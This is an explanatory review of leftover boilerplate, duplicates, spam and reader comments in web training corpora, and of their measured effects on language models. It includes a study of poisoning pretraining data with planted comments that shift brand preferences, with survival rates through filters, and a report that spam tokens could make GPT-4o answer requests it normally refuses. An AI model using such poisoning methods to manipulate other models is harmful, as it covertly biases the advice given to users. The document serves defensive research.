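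One part of the 2026 study comes close to holding the pages fixed, although its purpose was to collect more data. Li and colleagues merged the pages that survived under any of the three extractors. When a page had more than one surviving version, they picked one at random for the first corpus. For the second, they chose the Resiliparse version if there was one, then Trafilatura, then jusText. The two corpora contain the same pages, but the text differs on roughly a fifth to a quarter of them. The second corpus is slightly longer (57 billion tokens against 55 billion at the smallest scale) and probably contains more leftover boilerplate, because it uses the Resiliparse version of every page that has one.

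The corpus that favoured Resiliparse scored higher than the random corpus by 1.1 points with the small model and 1.8 points with the large one. The lead was only 0.1 points when the large model had twice as much training, and the random corpus was ahead by 0.4 points with looser quality filters. These are single runs, and random variation could easily hide the effect of a difference on a fifth of the pages. Even so, there is no sign in these results that a moderate amount of extra boilerplate makes a model less capable.

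### What the studies measured

All four comparisons tested base models, almost entirely on questions with correct answers. Penedo and colleagues chose their eight benchmarks partly because scores varied little between runs and rose steadily during training. Those criteria make sense for comparing datasets but would rule out many tests of character. They also studied bias in the dataset itself by counting which words occur together. The strongest links they found were between religion and romance, in phrases such as "christian dating". Such phrases sound like copy from dating sites, but counting them doesn't show how a model trained on them would talk.

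The 2024 study came closest to measuring values. Its wider set of 53 tasks included BBQ, a test with 55,006 questions about social stereotypes, and two sets of 60 questions on gender bias. But for each extractor, Li and colleagues reported only CORE and the average over all 53 tasks, which was 13.4 for Resiliparse, 12.5 for Trafilatura and 12.2 for WET. A ten-point change in the BBQ score would move this average by only about 0.2, so a sizeable change in stereotyping, in either direction, could have gone unnoticed.

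Ma and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the 2026 study added tables and code. In a closing note on ethics, Li and colleagues warn that better extraction could expose models to more toxic text, but they didn't test whether their models became ruder. None of the four groups reported how an extractor affected tone, persona or values, so their results don't show whether leftover boilerplate has an effect on these large enough to matter.

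### The missing measurement

Hugging Face acknowledges that having people rate the models' output would probably give the most reliable comparison of datasets, but says this is expensive and slow, and that the models would often need instruction tuning first. A first check would take little time or money, because Penedo and colleagues released all the models from their ablations. Someone could give the WET and Trafilatura models the openings of a thousand news articles, count how often each model's continuations turn into links, advertising or comments, and score the rest for tone. This would show whether base models learn these patterns, but not whether the patterns would persist in an assistant.

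A fuller experiment would choose its pages once, before extraction, and train a model on each of three versions of them. The first version would keep each article's recommendation widget, the second would keep its reader comments, and the third would instead add the same number of words from other articles. Because all three would contain the same main articles and the same total amount of text, neither page selection nor the amount of training text could explain a difference between the models. Each model would also need the same post-training, followed by scenario tests and forced choices with the labels swapped.

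Several runs per version would be necessary. If a score varies between identical runs with standard deviation σ, and each version has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

σ × √(2/*n*)

If the share of scenarios in which a model recommends the impulsive purchase has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs, then with three runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A real effect would have to be over 3 points to distinguish it from run-to-run variation.

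Li and colleagues estimate that training one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens takes 240 hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip. Nine such runs would take 2,160 hours, not counting post-training and testing. That is less than 3% of the estimated 80,000 hours that Penedo and colleagues used for their ablations.

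## Repeated and templated text found in published corpora

The training comparisons reveal little about what the leftover text contains. Other researchers have looked for it in corpora that had already been cleaned, counting repeated sentences, page templates and advertising. Few of them went on to test a model, and the clearest result from those who did concerns copying rather than tone or values.

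### What remained in C4

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4 from Common Crawl's WET files for April 2019. They judged most of that text to be gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages. They kept only lines that ended in punctuation and had at least three words, and removed any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages carried a warning to switch it on. They discarded whole pages that had fewer than five sentences or that contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (usually a sign of code) or any word from a list of obscenities. When the same three-sentence passage occurred more than once, they kept one copy.

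*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 before and after filtering. The unfiltered crawl had 1.1 billion English pages with 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4 has 365 million pages with 156 billion tokens. The filtering rules therefore kept a third of the pages but only 11% of the text.

The largest single source of the remaining text was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine-translated. Some older patents had also gone through text-recognition software, which misspells and drops words.

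The list of obscenities alone removed 30 million pages and a fifth of the text that would otherwise have been kept. In a sample of 100,000 of the removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while others were about medicine, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English, by a classifier's estimate. A model's tone could therefore depend on which text was removed during cleaning, as well as on the text that remained.

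Dodge and colleagues also compared the corpus with bias in a model's answers, which few audits do. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining used C4, 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" are positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The two results are consistent, but Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown a causal link. The word counts cover all of C4's text, so the result is not specific to boilerplate.

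The best-known repeated passage in C4 is a piece of wedding advice. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found the same 61 words 61,036 times in the training set. The passage starts "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements" and promises that the reader's guests will be amazed. The copies presumably come from a template, since it's unlikely that anyone typed the passage more than once. Together they amount to only about 3.7 million words, or 0.002% of the corpus, but a model that goes through C4 once still trains on the passage 61,036 times.

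Templates also produce text that is almost the same from page to page. Lee and colleagues show, for example, two C4 pages that advertise "affordable and convenient holiday flights", one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. The wording differs only in the places, a month and the number of flights a week. The largest group of near-copies in C4 had 250,933 members.

### The most common strings in ten corpora

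Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built counting and search tools and ran them on ten corpora. They counted every ten-token sequence, treating each punctuation mark as a separate token. Lines of repeated punctuation are the most common sequences in nearly every corpus, and text from website templates ranks just below them. The table gives examples from C4, mC4-en (the English part of a later, multilingual C4) and OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl.

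| Corpus | Sequence of ten tokens | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Ten question marks | 9 million |
| C4 | "You can follow any responses to this entry through the" | 752,000 |
| OSCAR | "(Opens in new window) Click to share on" | 15.7 million |
| OSCAR | "(Log Out / Change) You are commenting using" | 13.6 million |
| mC4-en | Ten full stops | 1.76 billion |
| mC4-en | Part of a web address for files in Shopify's online shops | 182 million |

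Two of these strings are the standard text around a blog's comment section, where comment spam appears. The counts are easy to misread. At least four of C4's ten most common sequences are overlapping pieces of one sentence about following responses through a feed. If that sentence occurs once per page, it is on about 0.2% of C4's pages. OSCAR's "Log Out" string runs from the end of one option in a comment form to the start of the next, so a single form may well contain it several times.

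Elazar and colleagues read 100 C4 documents that contain ten question marks in a row. In 68 of them the writer was being emphatic, as in "So what do u think" followed by a line of question marks. Another 18 were noise and 14 had to do with formatting. A filter for repeated symbols would therefore remove some emphatic writing along with the noise and formatting.

To find duplicate documents, researchers gave each text a short code computed from its characters and looked for codes that occurred more than once. In the Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with books, papers and code, 139 million of 211 million documents (66%) had at least one exact copy. Keeping one document from each group of copies would remove 35% of the documents. The Pile's builders also repeated some sources on purpose. In RedPajama, another large mixed corpus, about half the documents had copies. The most common document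 in OSCAR is a notice telling visitors that they must register to log in, which occurs 1.8 million times.

C4 had no exact duplicates because its builders had removed them, but it still contained a lot of repetitive text. To look for near-copies, Elazar and colleagues plotted how many documents had each length. Natural text should give a smooth curve, so a spike at one length suggests a template. They found that the spikes in C4 included pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each with a different number, and snippets of JavaScript. They also found many pages containing the same keywords in different orders, probably to attract search engines.

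It is unclear how much such text influences a model. Pretraining weights all tokens equally, but a model soon learns to predict a fixed sentence, and well-predicted tokens add little to the training loss. A token given a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01, while one given a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. After the first few thousand copies, the rest of the 61,036 wedding passages probably changed the model very little. Spam that keeps rewording the same message stays harder to predict, so it may well affect a model more than an equal amount of exact repetition.

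Rude text is more likely than navigation menus to influence a model's tone. Elazar and colleagues' toxicity classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), an earlier audit, covered 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 crawl, and its three detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of them for hate speech. These figures are rough because the detectors did not all flag the same pages and some of the flagged text was debate about racism or pornography.

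Luccioni and Viviano then ranked the pages by how easily a model trained on text like Wikipedia could predict them, a common measure of quality. In the best third, the share of pages with at least three sexual terms fell from 1.36% to 0.42%, but the share with hate speech hardly changed, going from 4.0% to 3.5% by one detector and from 5.2% to 5.8% by another.

### Copying in unprompted output

After counting duplicates, Lee and colleagues trained models on data without them. They made two cleaned versions of C4, each with a different method.

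One method removes whole documents that nearly duplicate others. It works like the fuzzy deduplication in FineWeb but with stricter settings (450 groups of 20 hash values), so two documents that share half their sequences have a 0.04% chance of a match, compared with about 5% in FineWeb. The program then checks each match by counting how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. Two 200-token pages count as duplicates if it counts fewer than 40 changes. The method removed 3.04% of C4's documents.

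The other method removes repeated passages but keeps the documents around them. The program joins the whole corpus into one string and sorts every ending of that string alphabetically. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with "banana", whose sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice in the word. Any repeated passage in a corpus likewise produces neighbours with the same beginning, so one pass through the sorted list finds them all. Lee and colleagues set the minimum length at 50 tokens, and 7.18% of all tokens in C4 belonged to a repeated passage at least that long.

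Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. Each model generated 100,000 unprompted texts of up to 512 tokens. The researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a run of 50 or more tokens that appears word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
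|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the training data, removing near-duplicates cut copying by a factor of ten, and removing repeated passages cut it by a factor of fourteen. After two passes, the factors were about six and nine, perhaps because a second pass itself duplicates the data. Models trained on the cleaned data were no worse at ordinary prediction, and in some tests they predicted new text better.

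Copying was much more common when the prompt came from a document that had duplicates in the training set. Given the first 32 tokens of such a document, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time. The models trained on cleaned data did so less often, but they still copied duplicated documents more than unique ones.

This is good evidence that repeated text changes what a base model writes, since the three training sets differed only in their duplicates and the effect is very large. It is less certain how far this applies to boilerplate. Lee and colleagues treated adverts, licences and famous quotations alike, and their impression was that much of the copied text was fairly innocuous, though they say a text-based game shouldn't repeat adverts for real products to its players. Their length threshold also excludes most of the text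 that matters here. The *Courier*'s spam comment is about fifteen tokens long, so a model could put it under every story it wrote, or keep repeating a short stock joke, without raising the score.

Later research supports the finding but adds limited new evidence. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on deduplicated data memorise less, but it took new measurements of the same three models. It also suggests that some copying persists because any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that deduplication had by then become normal for large models. Among publicly known models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, only GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 were clear exceptions, though some developers had not described their data well enough to tell. Elazar and colleagues mention contradictory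 evidence, from a corpus with less web text, about the effects of duplication.

All of these measurements come from base models, so the percentages don't carry over to chat. A model that tends to recite an advert when given no task won't necessarily recommend the product when someone asks for advice.

### FineWeb, line by line

FineWeb is newer than C4 and more carefully cleaned, so the low-quality text left in it is a better guide to recent practice. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label all 328,472 lines of 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model received up to fifteen consecutive lines at a time. It marked each line as clean or described what was wrong with it, and it could create new descriptions as it went.

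The model produced 547 descriptions. Henriksson and colleagues reclassified as clean those that were rare or covered mostly good text, then used another model to help sort the remaining 382 into eight groups. The right-hand column of the table is based on their counts.

| Type of line | Share of lines | Lines per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% | 1,416 |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% | 66 |
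| Bibliographical references | 2.67% | 44 |
| Promotion and spam | 2.23% | 37 |
| Contact details | 1.19% | 19 |
| Navigation and interface | 1.01% | 17 |
| Technical details and metadata | 1.00% | 16 |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.91% | 15 |
| Offensive or inappropriate text | 0.74% | 12 |

Nearly one line in seven was not clean text, even though the corpus had already been extracted, filtered and deduplicated. Promotional lines were more than twice as common as navigation lines, so the extractor seems to have removed menus more effectively than promotional text. However, the promotional category includes both spam and ordinary advertising, and recommendation widgets and comment spam are not counted separately. The shares are also based on line counts, and a line can be two words or a whole paragraph.

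Two people checked the labels on 726 lines. Henriksson and colleagues report their agreement with the model as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *p* is the share of lines on which two judges agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by luck, then

κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

The average κ for labeling lines as clean or not clean was 0.73. When 86% of lines are clean, two judges guessing at that rate would agree 76% of the time, so a κ of 0.73 corresponds to agreement on just over 93% of lines. This may overstate the model's accuracy, because the checkers saw its label first and only corrected it when they disagreed. GPT-4o mini also tended to mark mild language as toxic, sometimes including "shut up", so the offensive group is probably too large.

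To see whether these lines matter, Henriksson and colleagues trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to score a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. The low-scoring lines included tag lists, patent numbers and a bank's copyright notice. They made one version of the sample without the worst 8% of lines and another without the worst 25%. They then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on the original and both filtered versions, five times each with different random starts.

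The only test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description and guessing scores 25%. Models trained on either cleaned version finished at about 31%. Henriksson and colleagues report that this was only 0.1 points higher than with the original data, but the models trained on cleaned data reached the original's best score about 6,000 steps earlier, which is roughly a third fewer steps.

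The repeated runs make this comparison more reliable than most of the extractor comparisons. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a quarter of the lines removed went through the remaining text about one and a third times. Henriksson and colleagues have not compared their filtering with removing lines at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from dropping these particular lines. They also removed all eight groups together and did not measure tone, so their results cannot show whether the promotional lines had made the original models more promotional.

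Some of the junk text that has recently entered web corpora was put there on purpose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that Common Crawl holds 564 documents from three sites running crawler traps, which feed crawlers endless generated pages, or similar tools that serve deliberately false text. They also found that one page from a trap has reached FineWeb.

### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

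Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, but outsiders can often inspect the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its list of tokens, called the vocabulary, contains traces of the text developers used to build it.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If the sample is full of the Chinese phrase 在线观看 ("watch online"), the three bytes that make up each character soon merge. If the pairs 在线 and 观看 are frequent enough, each becomes a token, and if they keep occurring side by side, a later merge joins them into one. In English, the program normally splits text at spaces first, which prevents whole phrases from merging. Written Chinese has no spaces between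 words, so a common slogan can become a single token. Tokens are numbered in the order they are merged, so a low number suggests a frequent string.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary, and within days Tianle Cai, a researcher at Princeton, published a list of its 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, a report from MIT Technology Review, only three were phrases people might use in everyday conversation. The others were related to gambling or pornography, and the longest was an offer of free Japanese porn videos. The phrases probably came from spam websites that hijack unrelated pages to spread their advertisements. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication.

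Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary more systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Six experts reviewed every Chinese token of more than two characters and classified 773 as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 related to adult content. Their definition is broad and includes phrases that are merely unusual or useless, such as "free video" or "leave something for the master". The latter sounds like the prompt above a guestbook.

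A table in both versions of the paper gives the polluted share as 46.6%, which implies about 1,660 long Chinese tokens in total. But in the conference version, Zhang and colleagues write that there are more than 3,500, which would make the share no more than about 22%. The count of 773 polluted tokens is therefore a safer figure than the percentage.

Other vocabularies had far fewer polluted tokens. A detector the team trained on the experts' labels found 48 in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 17 in DeepSeek's. GPT-4's older vocabulary had none, which Zhang and colleagues take as a possible sign of cleaner data. This is weak evidence, because a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens can't contain many spam tokens, however polluted the data. Llama 3's, for example, has only about a hundred long Chinese tokens.

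#### From the vocabulary to the training data

A spam token shows that the phrase was common in the text used to build the tokenizer. That text may differ from the model's training data, because developers can build a tokenizer from an early sample and clean the main corpus afterwards. Cai complained that the corpus used to train the tokenizer "is not clean", and thought OpenAI might not have cleaned its Chinese data properly (reprinted in Fanatical Futurist, 2024).

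Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how much spam there was. On corpora whose contents they could count, they fitted a curve linking a token's number *i* to its frequency,

*F* = *a* × *i*ᵇ

where *b* is negative, so later tokens are rarer. They then tested the method on mC4, the multilingual version of C4. It predicted that polluted tokens made up 3.13% of the Chinese text, and a direct count gave 2.14%. An error of almost half is tolerable for a rough estimate. The count itself matters too, because mC4 is open and there is no doubt that the spam is in it. On one news page, the article was normal, but the name of a gambling game appeared 67 times, concentrated at the top and bottom of the page.

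For GPT-4o, they used the Chinese name of a Japanese adult film actress, which is token number 185,946. The curve gave the name's share of the Chinese text as 0.000085%. They divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention it, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and built a new tokenizer, in which the name became token 181,497, quite close to its number in GPT-4o. But the Pile is mostly English, so the check tested a share of 0.5% of all the text, a much larger amount than 0.5% of the Chinese part.

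Zhang and colleagues also write that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". This ratio seems to measure the amount of text each takes up. The name has five characters and the greeting two, a ratio of 2.5, and their token numbers are so close that the curve implies nearly equal frequencies. Even equal frequencies would be strange for an ordinary sample of Chinese. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the estimate. It also assumes that the tokenizer's text resembled the training data.

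#### What the tokens do to the model

The same team asked models to explain or repeat single tokens. GPT-4o explained 88.0% of ordinary Chinese tokens correctly but only 43.7% of the polluted ones. It repeated 96.0% of the ordinary tokens exactly but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary breaks the spam phrases into smaller pieces, repeated all of them. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for its later models up to at least GPT-5, and the ones the team tested had similar trouble.

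Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining and absent from later training. They note that GPT-4o tends to respond to one spam token with others, as if it had learned them together. But models also fail this way when a token is in the vocabulary and almost never in the training data, because they can't learn what it means. If OpenAI removed most of the spam after building the tokenizer, GPT-4o would fail on these tokens for that reason. Its poor performance on them is therefore consistent with either a dirty training corpus or a fairly clean one.

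These faults appear when a prompt contains one of the tokens. According to the MIT Technology Review report, users found that such prompts could make GPT-4o give completely unrelated answers or, in rare cases, answer requests it would normally refuse. This weakness in handling certain inputs need not affect other conversations. Testing whether the spam had changed the model's preferences would require asking it for advice in ordinary words, such as whether to put a month's wages into an online lottery, and comparing its answers with those of a model trained on the same data without the gambling pages. For GPT-4o, only OpenAI could train that second model.

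## Reader comments, from web page to model preference

Outsiders can make that kind of comparison with small models. In 2026, Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did so using short texts that imitate reader comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they first estimate how often text from a comment section reaches a training corpus. They then train models with and without texts that praise one brand over another, and measure which brand each model favours. They study poisoning, which means planting text in training data to change a model, but many of the measurements also apply to ordinary spam.

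### How many comments survive cleaning

Graf and colleagues break the first question into three steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filters)

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for traces of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them.

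They simulated the other two steps. They worked on saved copies of the pages, so nothing went onto a live site, and replaced the real comments with their own question-and-answer texts, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through Resiliparse and the filters behind Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. The last column of the table applies their percentages to the 181,857 pages.

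| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,183 |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 4,446 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,280 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 517 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 244 |

The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages whose comments Resiliparse kept. For the whole chain,

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

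so about 0.13% of crawled pages, or one in 750, would carry a planted comment into the corpus.

The filters remove far more comments than the extractor does, but only by removing whole pages. Many of the pages that fail the language step are presumably not in English. If English pages pass the other two filters at the same rates as other pages, a page like the *Courier*'s has about a 14% chance of passing the filters once its comments are in the extracted text.

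Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Using that rate in the chain gives 0.18%. This figure is better for comments already in training corpora, because those comments were on the page when the crawler arrived and had got past any moderator. A simulation can't show how many planted comments a real site would have deleted.

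Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that do. In Olmo 3's counts, 15% of extracted documents pass the address, quality and language filters. Dividing 0.13% by 0.15 gives a little under 1%, so perhaps one in a hundred documents in the filtered corpus contains such a comment. This is a rough guess, since the two sets of filters may not match exactly.

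The share is much smaller when measured in tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens long, and the average page had 1,329 tokens after extraction with Resiliparse in the 2024 extractor measurements. If 1% of documents each had one such comment, those comments would make up about 0.04% of all tokens.

The 3.4% is probably the least reliable number in the chain. An appendix to the same paper lists 372,883 pages with comment software, twice as many pages as the team reports scanning for the main estimate, so the two counts must come from different samples. The paper's introduction also gives the final result as 0.15%. The whole estimate covers only one pipeline, and another extractor might well keep fewer than 71.9% of the comments, since Resiliparse let through much more unwanted text than Trafilatura in Foley's benchmark.

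### Comment settings in extractors

Some of that difference comes from settings. According to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, the extractor includes comment sections at the bottom of articles unless the user turns them off. A corpus builder who uses the default settings will therefore collect some comments. The extractor also has a precision preset, which prunes comments more aggressively and discards sections full of links.

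Resiliparse's handling of comments is less clear. Its *HTML2Text* reference page lists an option to "treat comment sections as main content", but gives the default as "None" without explaining the effect. A separate guide lists navigation blocks, sidebars, footers and some advertisements among the things main-content mode removes, but doesn't mention comments. Graf and colleagues' result is more informative than the documentation, since Resiliparse kept most comments in their setup.

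Hugging Face built FineWeb using Trafilatura's precision preset, so the corpus should contain fewer comments than Trafilatura's defaults would give. It is less clear whether Hugging Face turned comment extraction off altogether. Its demo of the FineWeb pipeline has options for precision and deduplication but none for comments, and the underlying code may be set either to keep them or to drop them.

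Some corpus builders have explicitly chosen whether to keep comments. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, uses Trafilatura with the same precision preset and turns comments off. *SWEb* (2024), a corpus for the Scandinavian languages, uses its own extractor, trained on 1,280 of the 1,380 pages that annotators marked line by line. The annotators were told to keep user comments on blogs and articles, exclude menus and buttons, and allow product pages only if they had a description of at least three complete sentences.

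There are reasonable arguments for both keeping and removing comments. Comments contain informal language and disagreement that articles often lack, which is useful in a language with relatively little text online. But an extractor that keeps them has no obvious way to separate a reader's question about the clinic from spam about making $6,200 a month at home. Neither corpus comes with a test of how this choice affects a model's tone.

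### Advertisements that scripts load

Most advertising never reaches Common Crawl's text, although it seems like an even more obvious source of sales talk. The crawler saves the HTML that a site's server sends and does not run the page's scripts. On many sites, that HTML contains only an empty box and a script in place of the ad. When a person opens the page, their browser runs the script, an automated auction picks the advertiser, and the ad appears in the box.

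Graf and colleagues checked 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the crawl. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders and 0.15% were image banners without text. They found no text advertisements, but could not classify the other 6.9% of slots.

They then fetched 10,000 pages again with a browser that runs scripts. Most slots filled up, but 75.9% of them held a frame, a small embedded page whose contents the browser keeps separate from the main page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself. About two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google displays when no advertisement fills the slot, such as "Discover more Programming Computer Microsoft", and the rest was stray code. So a crawler that runs scripts would not collect much advertising copy either.

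The count leaves out sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that publishers place themselves. These can be part of the HTML and, along with shop pages and spam, probably account for many of the promotional lines that Henriksson and colleagues found in FineWeb.

A crawl may capture or miss the headlines in a recommendation widget, depending on how the page loads them. If an outside network supplies the *Courier*'s "You may also like" box through a script, the crawl probably contains an empty box. If the newspaper's own software writes the list into the page, the headlines are in the HTML. Since a site's own software more often lists the site's own stories, training corpora may contain less clickbait from outside networks than a person browsing the same pages would see. This is a guess, because Graf and colleagues did not count widgets separately.

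Some comment systems also load through scripts, and a crawler will miss their comments for the same reason. But in the appendix count, 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, which normally writes comments into the page. Graf and colleagues also found that comments generally appear in the saved HTML.

### Comment spam written by language models

Until a few years ago, a spammer who wanted to post thousands of comments mostly had to repeat the same one. Writing something specific to each article took human time, so it was worth doing only where the likely reward was high. With language models, spammers can produce specific comments with little effort. Moderators now see spam that makes a plausible remark about the article, sometimes adds an invented personal memory, and then mentions a product or website.

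Such a comment under the *Courier*'s story might read: "My grandfather used to fish under Mill Bridge, so this made me a little sad. At least the long detour gives me time for the word puzzles on my favourite app!" This looks like chat from a local reader until the last few words. The older style of spam, about making $6,200 a month, is so openly promotional that a person would spot it at once, and a simple list of phrases might catch it too.

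Language models weaken several of the usual defences against comment spam. Deduplication removes repeated text, but a model can write a different comment for every page. Rules that match common spam phrases will find none, and classifiers that select for fluent, natural English will let the comments through.

The survival estimates suggest that the filters were never very sensitive to comments, so better-written spam does not necessarily mean that much more spam now gets into training data. Pages with planted comments passed the filters at similar rates to pages with their original comments. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly. A comment's survival probably depends mostly on the page around it. Better writing may therefore help spam more by getting it past human moderators, so that it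 is on the page when the crawler arrives, than by getting it past the filters. Once in the corpus, each reworded comment may also have more influence than a repeated slogan, because reworded messages stay harder to predict.

Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors could strip comments first or filter them separately. They also suggest comparing snapshots of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. A filter applied to each comment separately would at least evaluate the right text, but it would still have to detect that the puzzle app is the point of the comment about the grandfather.

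### Training on planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues tested what such text does to a model using three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short texts that ask a question and answer it in favour of the same company, each for a different reason. One text, for example, recommends Citroën for rough roads because its cars supposedly handle uneven ground better. They used forty of each pair's texts for training and kept the other twenty for testing.

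They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the web portion of Dolma 3. The planted texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and a clean model of each size had none. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. These conversations contained no planted text.

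The test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in which company is named where. A model favours Citroën on a question if

log *p*(answer favouring Citroën) > log *p*(same answer with the names swapped)

and its score is the percentage of test questions on which it favours the planted company. A model with no preference should score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many points higher the other models scored than the clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

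| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.001% planted | After fine-tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The effect on base models is large. At the highest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. The test questions give reasons that were not in the training texts, so the model had learned something more general than forty particular answers.

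At the lowest dose, the effect seems to grow with model size, but the larger models also trained on more copies of each planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest and 52 billion for the largest. If a planted text is about 50 tokens long, a set of forty has about 2,000 tokens, so a dose of 0.001% means around 13 copies of each text for the smallest model and 260 for the largest. The smallest model at a dose of 0.01% had about 130 copies and moved 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% had about 140 and moved 11.1. So the number of copies may matter more than their share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same for hidden triggers planted in training data.

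The 0.1% dose is much higher than ordinary spam is likely to reach. It would mean about 26,000 copies of each text for the largest model. By the rough estimate above, even one 50-token comment for the same brand on every page with comments would be only about 0.04% of tokens. Real comments also praise competing brands, whereas all the planted texts for a pair took the same side. The lowest dose is therefore more realistic, and it still moved the largest base model by 11.2 points.

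#### What remained after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, or 14%. Those 2.6 points may not be real, because they amount to only one or two of the sixty test questions, and the largest model's remaining effect hardly changed when the dose rose a hundredfold. But the score was above the clean model's at every size and dose, so a small preference probably remained on average.

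These results come from planted texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which few reader comments resemble. Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment at the highest dose with two other layouts, one that labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:" and one with no labels. All three layouts moved the largest base model by 18 to 19 points. After fine-tuning, the "Q:" and "A:" layout still had an effect of 2.2 points, but the unlabelled layout had none (−0.3). The unlabelled layout is the closest of the three to a comment section, so the evidence that ordinary comments have a lasting effect is weaker than the main results suggest.

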